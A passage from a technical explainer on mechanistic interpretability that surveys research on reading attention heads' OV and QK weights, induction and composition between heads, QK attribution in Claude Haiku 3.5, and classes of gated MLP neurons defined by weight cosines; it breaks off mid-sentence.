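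Gentile and colleagues also used the method to study what fine-tuning changes. After fine-tuning CLIP to recognise flowers, they found that the heads' writing directions had barely moved. They then decomposed the difference between the old and new OV matrices, and the main directions of that difference had descriptions such as "alpine flowers". Because the method needs only weights, an analyst can compare two versions of a model directly, without guessing which inputs would reveal the change.

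For every head in the language model Llama 3.2 1B, Cho and colleagues took the three strongest reading directions of the OV matrix and the strongest directions of the QK matrix. They treated each direction like a learned feature. A language model wrote a description from texts in which the direction was strongly present, and a test checked whether the description predicted which other texts contained the direction. The test's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, runs from 0 to 1, and guessing would score 0.143.

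One head in layer 11 has one reading direction described as references to Christmas and related holidays (score 0.93) and another described as pumpkin spice and Halloween celebrations (0.96). The description of a head in layer 2 refers to the start, effective date or duration of events (1.00). Many other directions score zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may represent something too abstract to be found by a method that looks for shared wording in texts.

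They also warn that a high score doesn't show that a direction is meaningful, because earlier studies found that such tools can produce plausible explanations for random directions. They argue that singular vectors matter anyway, because the head's own weights determine them, and they add an experiment in which removing a direction changes where the head attends. But that direction belongs to the QK matrix, so the experiment doesn't support the descriptions of what OV directions read.

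Gentile and colleagues' main results concern a head's writing directions, whereas Cho and colleagues describe the reading directions and leave the writing directions unnamed. From the description "Halloween celebrations", an analyst can learn what the head picks up, but not whether it passes that on unchanged, turns it into "October" or lowers its score. Elhelo and Geva's objection to Millidge and Black therefore still applies, although describing both directions in each pair would answer it.

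Cho and colleagues also measured how much each of 800 words affects the model's answers to 150 questions. Words with specific meanings, such as famous names, generally affect the answers more than vague ones. Words with larger effects also tend to have larger dot products with the top reading directions of the OV matrices. If this holds for bare embeddings too, names and other specific words may appear in many heads' salient mappings partly because heads in general respond to them, and not because they are central to what a particular head does.

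### Starting from what a head writes on real text

Recording a head's outputs avoids the question of which inputs it actually gets. *Head Pursuit* does this for models that generate text, including some that also take images. It takes a head's outputs on many samples and looks for a small set of unembedding directions that together reconstruct all of them well, instead of reading off the top tokens for one vector at a time. The tokens for those directions describe the head. The method can then rank heads by how relevant they are to a chosen concept.

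The main evidence for the ranking is that editing as few as 1% of the heads can reliably suppress or strengthen the concept in the model's output. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, that would be about ten heads. The tests cover question answering, toxic language, image classification and image captioning.

In CLIP, describing heads from recorded outputs can be compared directly with describing them from weights. Gentile and colleagues ran the bird test with TextSpan, an earlier method that describes whole heads from their outputs on a large set of images. Removing the heads that TextSpan linked to backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.9% to 68.0%, while removing single directions raised it to 70.6%. So whole heads and recorded outputs gave most of the gain. Using weights and single directions added 2.6 points and needed no images to produce the descriptions.

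The six-token country head shows what each kind of analysis returns. Suppose the sample text mentions France and Egypt but never Japan:

| Method | Result for the country head | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Salient mappings | France: Paris; Egypt: Cairo; Japan: Tokyo | Whether the head ever attends to these tokens |
| Singular value decomposition | Three pairs with strengths 3, 2 and 1 | Whether the text contains such inputs |
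| Fitting recorded outputs | Paris and Cairo | What the head read, and its response to Japan |

Recorded outputs reflect the head's attention and the vectors it actually reads, so the result can't include a function that the head never used on the sample, and for the same reason it can't include Tokyo. Like Millidge and Black's approach, this one lists outputs without inputs, so an analyst would have to trace the attention back to find out that the head had read country names. None of these studies runs all three kinds of analysis on the same heads, so it is unclear how often they would agree on what a real head does.

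## How a head selects what it reads

An analyst who knows only the country head's OV matrix can't tell whether the head ever writes "Paris", because that also depends on the QK matrix. Heads with similar OV matrices can do quite different jobs. In GPT-2 small, name movers and induction heads both copy the token they attend to, but a name mover attends to the name of the person who should receive the drink, while an induction head attends to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared.

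### Scores for pairs of tokens

The attention score, $x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} / \sqrt{d_{head}}$, is the input to the softmax. Apart from the division, it is the dot product of a query, $x_i W_Q$, from the current position $i$ and a key, $x_j W_K$, from position $j$. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is fixed. So if each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of parts from the two positions.

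The simplest parts to try are token embeddings, which give a table much like $M$:

$$C = E\, W_Q W_K^{\top} E^{\top}$$

Each row stands for a token at the current position and each column for a token the head might attend to. The embedding matrix appears on both sides because the head reads at both positions.

Suppose the country head's vocabulary also includes "capital" and "the". When attending from "capital", the head gives "France", "Egypt" and "Japan" scores of 6, 5 and 4 (after the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$), and every other pair of tokens scores zero. In the text "Japan capital", the last position puts $e^4/(e^4+1)$, or 98%, of its attention on "Japan", and the head writes "Tokyo" at nearly full strength. In the text "Japan the", both scores are zero, so the attention splits evenly and the head still writes "Tokyo" at half strength. A token that scores zero can still receive attention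 because the attention weights at each position must sum to 1.

This table is exact only for heads in the first layer, and it leaves out word order. Some heads attend mainly by position, for example to the token just before the current one, which a table of token pairs can't show. More seriously, many heads select positions by information that isn't in the token there.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and raises the score of "Sally". The QK matrix has to find a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which is harder than the OV matrix's task of copying that token.

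The token table $C$ can't represent this rule, because the embedding of "Sally" contains nothing about "Aunt", and in another text the head would have to link "Aunt" to "Rose". Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where any token can follow any other.

The missing information comes from a head in an earlier layer. This previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes a version of the token it finds there, so the vector at "Sally" comes to include a trace of "Aunt". The induction head's key picks up that trace. Let $P$ be the OV matrix of the previous-token head, $e_s$ the embedding of the current token, and $e_t$ the embedding of the token just before the position under consideration. The induction head's score then includes the term

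$$e_s\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, P^{\top} e_t^{\top}$$

which is large when $s$ and $t$ are the same token. The matching rule belongs to the two heads together and becomes visible only after multiplying by $P$. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues checked this with their eigenvalue test for copying. Both this product and the OV table had strongly positive eigenvalues for the induction heads.

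### Splitting the score into pairs of features

In a large model, many heads and MLP layers contribute to the vector at "Sally", so writing out every path is impractical. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead split the vectors into learned features. They called this method QK attribution and used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

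They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few features out of a large stock, on the residual stream at each layer. They then run a prompt and write the vector at each position as

$$x = \sum_m a_m f_m + \text{bias} + \text{error}$$

where $f_m$ is a feature's direction and $a_m$ is how active the feature is. Putting this sum into both sides of the score and multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

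$$a_m\, a'_n\, \left(f_m\, W_Q W_K^{\top} f_n^{\top}\right)$$

Here $a_m$ belongs to the query position and $a'_n$ to the key position. These terms, together with those for the bias and the error, add up to the score before division by a fixed constant. The analyst sorts the terms by size and reads the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only from the input to the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

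The earlier step, which moves "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", also depended on more than word order. The heads responsible matched "first name" features in the query with features for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of word order out of this analysis, so it may still influence where these heads attend.

When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", two matches ran in parallel. "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" in the query matched "name of aunt or uncle" in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. A single pair of query and key directions couldn't produce this pattern, because two strong matches would make the cross terms strong too.

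Another example shows how much an OV matrix can leave out, because the model's answer depends on which heads attend. Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit, and writes features for a plausible property. Another set attends when they don't fit, and writes features for a discordant statement. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the question. The same heads distinguish $18+5=23$ from $18+6=23$.

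The weights alone also provide evidence about these heads, since the eigenvalues of the QK matrix skew positive for those that detect agreement and negative for those that detect disagreement. But QK attribution in general uses activations as well as weights. The factor in brackets depends only on weights once the features are fixed, but finding the features requires training on the model's activations, and $a_m$ and $a'_n$ come from a particular prompt.

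Another difficulty is that the number of terms in a score grows quadratically with the number of active features. With 50 active features at each position, a single score has 2,500 terms. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) raises this problem and adds that the features that determine where a head attends need not be the ones that matter for what it writes. Finding the features that a head copies may therefore not explain why it attended to them. The paper also questions whether features trained on a layer's input are the right parts to use.

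In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces of the queries and keys instead. In language models, they identify subspaces for semantic categories and for binding (which items in a text belong together), and they attribute attention scores to these subspaces. This avoids a long list of feature pairs, but computing the covariances also requires running the model on data.

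### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying a head across a broad sample of text. The tool displays attention patterns, searches for clusters in the queries, keys and outputs, and computes QK attributions for any pair of positions. It also computes OV attributions, which split what the head writes into pairs of a feature read and a feature written.

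Luger and colleagues examined a head that performs induction on rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. The strongest feature pair in the attention score combines a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side copies the line break, as it would in literal induction, so the OV matrix alone would not distinguish this head from other copying heads. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, match antonyms, or match "aunt" with "uncle".

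The answer-selection head was harder to describe. Kamath and colleagues had earlier found heads for multiple-choice questions that match a "correct answer" feature in the key to a query feature for answering such a question. Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's answer. But when Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on general text, none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. The head also played a part in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. It always copied content from the position it attended to. In each case, the key had a feature marking some content as relevant, and the query had a feature for being about to produce that kind of content.

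Since the features differed from case to case, the head could have one general function or many similar ones. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. By contrast, when they ran this test on a head with three unrelated functions, starting from a feature for years, they found only features about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples. "Relevant content" is also so broad that it is hard to think of an example that would contradict it.

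The third head attends to the item that doesn't belong, although its top tokens, mostly places with some people and teams, at first suggest that it links related names. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference among the cities would do this about 20% of the time.

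Luger and colleagues traced the effect to the geometry of the queries and keys. After subtracting the average over countries and the average over cities, they found that a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a mean cosine of +0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the relation. They call this same-set suppression.

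The pattern is much less clear on ordinary text. Many of the head's strongest examples don't obviously fit, and some aren't about places. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution showed that the vector at "a" contained a Zambian feature, which an earlier head had written there when it attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

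Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. But with 51 other African countries, the median attention was only 0.27. A mismatch of countries explains some of the attention, but not why it was so much higher with "Ivory Coast" than with most alternatives. Luger and colleagues regard same-set suppression as only part of what the head does with places.

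### Inputs that earlier heads wrote

The Zambian feature at "a" and the trace of "Aunt" at "Sally" are both examples of composition, in which one head writes something that a later head reads. The later head can use it in its queries, its keys or its values. Composition through queries or keys changes where the later head attends, and composition through values changes what it moves. Elhage and colleagues proposed measuring the connection from the weights. For queries, their composition score is

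$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert\; \lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert}$$

where (1) is the earlier head, (2) is the later head, $W_{QK}$ is $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The version for keys transposes $W_{QK}$, and the version for values replaces it with the later head's OV matrix. The score is zero if the later head reads none of the directions in which the earlier one writes.

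Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that this score is mostly noise in GPT-2 small. They tested it on the names task, where inhibition heads shift a name mover's attention away from the repeated name. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The results were clearer when they used singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into its 64 pairs of reading and writing directions and scored each pair separately. One pair in inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with name mover 9.9. A head that detects repeated tokens also connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two of its pairs.

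These small channels affect behaviour. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more the name mover attends to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing the top-scoring pair from a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the top-scoring pair in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the pair with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04, so the directions in which a head writes most strongly were again not the ones that mattered for the name mover's attention.

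The channel carries the position of a name in the list, not the name itself. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of an inhibition head with a multiple of one writing direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the name mover avoided the first or the second name, whatever the names were. In a task with longer lists, three such directions together could steer the name mover to particular items. Setting the right values for them raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects, but the arrangement began to break down at around nine or ten objects.

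A token table has no entry for "avoid the second name", so it can't describe this signal. On Wang and colleagues' copying test, head 9.9 scores 100% and the inhibition heads score 0%.

But the method also missed the best-known example of composition. Merullo and colleagues found no standout pair linking a previous-token head to an induction head. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, recover such links by ignoring how strongly each head reads or writes along a direction. They compare the whole subspace in which one head writes with the whole subspace that a later head reads:

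$$PK = \sum_i \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already used. The total ranges from zero to the head dimension, and it equals the number of shared dimensions when the subspaces overlap exactly.

The country head shows how the two measures differ. Suppose a later head takes its values from the capitals, with different strengths in each case:

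| What the later head reads | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, Cairo and Tokyo with strengths 3, 2 and 1 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Paris, Cairo and Tokyo with strengths 1, 2 and 3 | 0.42 | 3 |
| Only countries | 0 | 0 |

The composition score falls when the later head reads weakly what the earlier one writes strongly, even though it reads exactly the same directions.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both measures by ranking pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checking how early the 36 heads with known roles in the names task appeared. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would get roughly 0.25, since 36 of the 144 heads count as correct, so the composition score was barely better than chance. The projection kernel also averaged higher in two other models with fewer than a billion weights. But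 a measure can score well on this test by finding the right heads, even if the links between them are wrong. Some links that Wang and colleagues had established did not appear even among the 30 strongest of each type.

Because the projection kernel ignores strength, pairs of heads that share many unimportant directions could easily rank above a pair that communicates through a single important one. In GPT-2 small, two random subspaces of this size would have a projection kernel of about 5.3. A channel with a single shared direction, like the ones that Merullo and colleagues found, can add at most 1 to a pair's total.

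Neither measure identifies what one head passes to another. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 4.7 had unusually strong links to many others, but they had to run the model to learn that in this head each position attends mostly to itself. Merullo and colleagues used composition scores to find a previously unstudied head, 8.3, that connects strongly to the name mover. Head 8.3 attends from verbs to plausible objects, for example from "eating" to "pork", but using its main writing direction to steer the name mover gave inconsistent results.

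### Different signals into the same head

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use singular directions and the model's activations on a prompt to explain attention on that prompt. For a head that attends from one token to another, they decompose its QK matrix into paired query and key directions. They also split the vector at each position into the contributions of the embedding and of every earlier head and MLP layer. Each pairing of a contribution with a direction is a candidate signal, so a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has roughly 7,500 candidates on the query side and as many on the key side.

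The method then estimates how much each candidate adds to the attention weight and removes the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals traces a circuit back through the model. On the names task, the circuits for GPT-2 small average 85 parts and 154 links. Across the tasks studied, most signals use a single singular direction.

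GPT-2 small uses two distinct circuits for the names task, depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because its query contains a matching signal. When the right answer is the first name, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. It copies a name in both cases, so the difference can't be seen in its OV matrix. The result agrees well with the positional signal that Merullo and colleagues found in the same model, although both studies derive their directions using singular value decomposition and so aren't fully independent.

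Circuits in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, varied more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names. In a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same heads but partly different signals. The circuits differed more between less closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.88 for family relationship. Because there were only six language pairs, Franco and colleagues rightly treat this result as suggestive.

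A language model describes each signal, and a second check tests whether the description fits the signal's strongest contexts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a larger Google model. The figure was lowest for the model most like those in current use, though three models can't establish a trend. The circuits also stop at MLP layers, because the method records the signals an MLP layer writes but does not trace what caused the layer to write them.

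Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query and key composition for models that rotate queries and keys according to position, because a head in such a model has no single QK matrix. Franco and colleagues removed this obstacle by applying the rotation to the input vectors instead, which leaves one fixed QK matrix per head. The inputs now depend on position, though, so calculating a score from weights alone would still require choosing positions.

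### Competition between keys

The attention between two tokens can change a lot even when their score stays the same. In "Japan capital", "Japan" scores 4 and the country head gives it 98% of its attention. In "France Japan capital", "Japan" still scores 4, but "France" scores 6 and gets 88% of the attention, leaving 12% for "Japan". QK attribution for "capital" and "Japan" would return the same terms in both texts.

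A head could use this competition to set priorities. The country head in effect attends to France if it is present, to Egypt if France is absent, and to Japan only if both are absent. Luger and colleagues study one pair of positions at a time, so they point out that they would miss such logic, and they don't know how often heads use it. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to pick out the competitors that matter. Franco and colleagues take the softmax into account, so a signal counts as important only if it raises one token's score relative to the others. That explains the attention on a given prompt but doesn't provide a rule for what the head will do when the competitors change.

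Same-set suppression may well depend on this kind of competition. The cosine of +0.01 means that a country's query has no special match with foreign cities. The head could attend to the foreign city only because it lowers the scores of the other four, in which case no feature pair between the country and the foreign city would explain the attention. In induction heads, a match competes with the first token of the text. The heads attend to that token and write almost nothing when they find no earlier match, so a match has to score higher than the first token to have much effect on what the head writes.

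## Input-output analysis of single neurons

A neuron is simpler than a head in that it reads only the vector at its own position, so positions don't compete for attention. Its weights fully determine what it adds to any given vector. Even so, most researchers have described neurons either by what activates them or by what they write, and have rarely compared the two.

### Descriptions that use only one side

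*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) introduced an influential analogy in which a neuron's reading vector is a key and its writing vector is a value. The MLP layer compares the residual stream with all its keys and adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matches. The analogy describes both what a neuron reads and what it writes, but it doesn't specify how a key relates to its own value.

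Later studies mostly concentrated on either the input or the output side. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis grouped the neurons of OPT, a family of Meta models, by the contexts that activate them. According to Gerstner and Schütze, Voita and colleagues found neurons in early layers that detect a specific token and then suppress it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied the output side by multiplying writing vectors by the unembedding matrix and looking at which tokens scored highest.

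Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, turned the output side into a set of roles:

- Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons lower them.
- Partition neurons raise one set of tokens and lower another.
- Entropy neurons write in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. This changes the vector's length, so the final normalisation makes the whole prediction more or less confident.
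- Attention deactivation neurons make a later head attend to the first token of the text, where it has almost no effect.

Gerstner and Schütze applied these roles to OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that only 2,735 of its 352,256 neurons (less than 1%) qualified for one. This figure depends partly on thresholds they had to choose.

Describing a neuron's role by its writing vector leaves out when the neuron writes, for instance whether the model already predicts the word that the neuron promotes. In a gated model, the writing vector doesn't even show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a word, because the neuron may multiply the vector by a negative number. Gerstner and Schütze had to guess the usual sign of that number from the reading vectors, and they warn that the guess is not very trustworthy.

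Earlier work had compared the two sides to some extent. Elhage and colleagues suggested in a footnote to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that neurons with opposed reading and writing vectors could delete information under certain conditions. Gurnee and colleagues computed the angles between the two vectors for GPT-2, but didn't interpret them.

### From one angle to three

For a neuron without a gate, a single number describes the relation:

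$$\cos(w_{in}, w_{out}) = \frac{w_{in}\cdot w_{out}}{\lVert w_{in}\rVert\,\lVert w_{out}\rVert}$$

If the cosine is close to 1, the neuron adds more of the direction it detects, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If it is close to −1, the neuron removes that direction, which they call depletion. If it is close to 0, the neuron writes something unrelated to what it reads, and they call it an orthogonal output neuron.

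A gated neuron has two reading vectors, and its writing vector may resemble either, both or neither. Suppose $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ both point towards "review". If $w_{gate}$ does too, the neuron strengthens "review" whenever it detects "review". If $w_{gate}$ instead detects that a verb is likely to come next, the neuron strengthens "review" only then. The cosine of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is the same in both cases, so telling them apart also requires the cosines of $w_{gate}$ with $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$.

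The signs of those two extra cosines carry no information on their own. The neuron writes

$$\text{Swish}(x \cdot w_{gate})\,(x \cdot w_{in})\; w_{out}$$

and reversing both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ leaves this unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The reversal does flip the signs of $\cos(w_{gate}, w_{out})$ and $\cos(w_{gate}, w_{in})$, so two neurons that behave identically can have opposite signs there. The sign of $\cos(w_{in}, w_{out})$ survives the reversal and does matter.

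Gerstner and Schütze therefore define six classes from the signed cosine of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ and the absolute value of the cosine of $w_{gate}$ and $w_{out}$. They count a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. The last column below gives each class's share of OLMo-7B's neurons, calculated from their counts.

| Class | $\cos(w_{in}, w_{out})$ | Size of $\cos(w_{gate}, w_{out})$ | Share in OLMo-7B |
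|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

A proportional change neuron writes to the direction its gate detects, by an amount that depends on something else. For example, it might detect "review" with its gate, then raise "review" if a verb is likely and lower it if not. Neurons in every class except orthogonal output write to a direction they read, and Gerstner and Schütze call them input manipulators.

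The third cosine, between the two reading vectors, only distinguishes typical from atypical members of a class. When all three vectors lie along one line, the first two cosines determine the third. But if the reading vectors are at right angles and the writing vector lies halfway between them, the writing vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and the neuron counts as an atypical enrichment neuron. In OLMo-7B, 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons and 604 of the 847 depletion neurons are atypical.

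### Two neurons with small vectors

Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, the first representing how strongly the model predicts "review" and the second how strongly it predicts a verb. An enrichment neuron has $w_{gate} = w_{in} = w_{out} = (1, 0)$. A conditional depletion neuron has $w_{gate} = (0, 1)$, $w_{in} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{out} = (-1, 0)$.

Suppose the stream is $(1, 1)$, so the model expects both. For the enrichment neuron, both dot products are 1. Swish(1) is about 0.73, so the activation is $0.73 \times 1$ and the neuron adds $(0.73, 0)$. The conditional depletion neuron has the same activation but a reversed writing vector, so it adds $(-0.73, 0)$ and removes most of "review". Ignoring normalisation, the first coordinate changes as follows for four different inputs:

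| Stream before | "Review" after the enrichment neuron | "Review" after the conditional depletion neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.73 | −0.27 |
| (1, −1) | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.73 | −1.27 |

In the top two rows, a verb is likely and the conditional depletion neuron moves "review" towards zero from either side. In the bottom two rows, it moves "review" further from zero, because Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs (Swish(−1) is about −0.27). With ReLU, the neuron would do nothing in those rows. This difference matters a good deal in real models, though researchers have often treated Swish as practically the same as ReLU.

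### Where the classes occur

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. Computing the cosines took less than a minute per model on one GPU, whereas finding the texts that most strongly activate each neuron of OLMo-7B took about 25 hours.

In every model, the median cosine of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, input manipulators make up 25% of all neurons and as much as 50% of those in layers 7–11. More than 80% of these input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons. The late layers have fewer input manipulators, and these are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

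The models differ in the details, especially in the first layer. In Yi-6B, 68% of the first layer's neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, but the next layers have almost none until a second wave around layers 11–17. The OLMo models also have a noticeable group of conditional depletion neurons after the enrichment wave. In OLMo-1B, this group peaks at 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16.

The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary. It is lenient in that the vectors can be 60 degrees apart, with only a quarter of the writing vector's squared length lying along the reading vector. But it is strict relative to chance, since two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 is therefore classed as "orthogonal output" even though its vectors are much more aligned than chance would explain.

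The cutoff matters for the largest class, the orthogonal output neurons. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted individual neurons by their cosines, they found no cluster at zero. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters that lean towards enrichment or depletion, so the class includes many weaker cases of the other classes. The percentages depend on the cutoff, but the shift from layer to layer doesn't, because it also appears in the medians.

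The plots also show that cosines close to 1 or −1 are very rare. A typical conditional enrichment neuron adds something similar to what it reads rather than simply amplifying it. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin", which would count as enrichment if the two vectors were similar enough.

### Double checking, and what a cosine can miss

In most neurons of these models, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$ are nearly orthogonal. Gerstner and Schütze argue that such a neuron may use both vectors to detect the same concept, rather than two unrelated ones, which they call double checking. For example, if $w_{gate} = (1, 0)$, $w_{in} = (0, 1)$, and a concept has the direction $(1, 1)$, the two reading vectors have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept.

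Double checking makes a neuron more selective. If both reading vectors were $(1, 0)$, the neuron would respond strongly across the half of the plane where the first coordinate is positive. With $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which is only a quarter of the plane. (Gerstner and Schütze say that the neuron activates positively only there, which isn't quite right. If both coordinates are slightly negative, the product of two negative numbers gives a small positive activation.)

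The best example among the main case studies is neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, written 29.4180. Its reading vectors are nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.03), yet the gate vector responds to "here" and "therein" and the input vector to "here" and "in". The neuron promotes "there", and its strongest activation is on "here or". In the other two examples, the reading vectors are far from perpendicular (cosines 0.48 and 0.50), so they can more easily represent the same concept.

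It is unclear how common double checking is. Any two perpendicular vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.71 with their sum, whether or not the sum represents a concept that the model uses. A neuron that checks two separate conditions, such as "review" and "a verb comes next", would therefore have the same cosines. By reading lists of tokens, Gerstner and Schütze found that the sum does represent such a concept in a few neurons.

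A cosine can be a poor guide to meaning because of double checking, and also because a single vector can combine several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate vector of one neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it into parts that respond to time expressions, to negation and to code for graphical interfaces. A language model wrote 40 sentences to match each description and 40 neutral ones, and the matching sentences activated the neuron more strongly in the examples shown.

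Mixtures like this can put a neuron in a misleading class. Suppose $w_{in}$ combines three perpendicular concepts equally, and $w_{out}$ combines one of them equally with two new perpendicular ones. Their cosine is 1/3, so the neuron counts as orthogonal output if its gate is unrelated, even though it strengthens one of the concepts it reads. If $w_{out}$ contained only the shared concept, the cosine would be 0.58 and the neuron would count as conditional enrichment, even though it writes only one of the three concepts it reads.

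OLMo-7B has at least one neuron, 29.4101, that the classes describe badly. Both of its reading vectors respond to "YouTube". It lowers the score of "YouTube" and promotes "views", "channels" and forms of "subscribe". A person would probably say that it replaces a name with related words or depletes the name, but by its cosines it is an orthogonal output neuron.

### A neuron that fits its weights

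Gerstner and Schütze closely examined one neuron from each class, all in the last four layers of OLMo-7B. They selected neurons whose writing vectors pointed clearly at a few tokens and compared the weights with the texts that activated the neurons most strongly.

All three weight vectors of the enrichment neuron, 28.4737, point towards "review" and similar tokens. One can correctly predict from this that the neuron is most active where "review" is already likely, and that it makes the word more likely still. Its strongest activation, 13.75, is on the line break after the description of an e-book, where the next word is "Reviews". Its strongest negative activation is only −2.25.

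The conditional depletion neuron, 29.10900, is fairly easy to interpret. It promotes "these" when the stream points towards "today" or "nowadays" and away from "these", presumably because "these days" would fit. The classes can be fragile, though. The cosine of this neuron's gate and writing vectors is −0.4992, and a change of less than 0.001 would have made it a depletion neuron.

### The "again" neuron

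The depletion neuron, 31.9634, is much harder to reconcile with its weights. Its writing vector points towards "again", and both reading vectors point away from it. (The 2025 paper reverses the signs of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$, which does not change what the neuron does.) The reading vectors have a cosine of 0.72, so their dot products with the stream should usually have the same sign. The activation would then be positive, and the neuron would add "again" where the model does not seem to be predicting it.

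Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, tested this expectation with a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of the two dot products:

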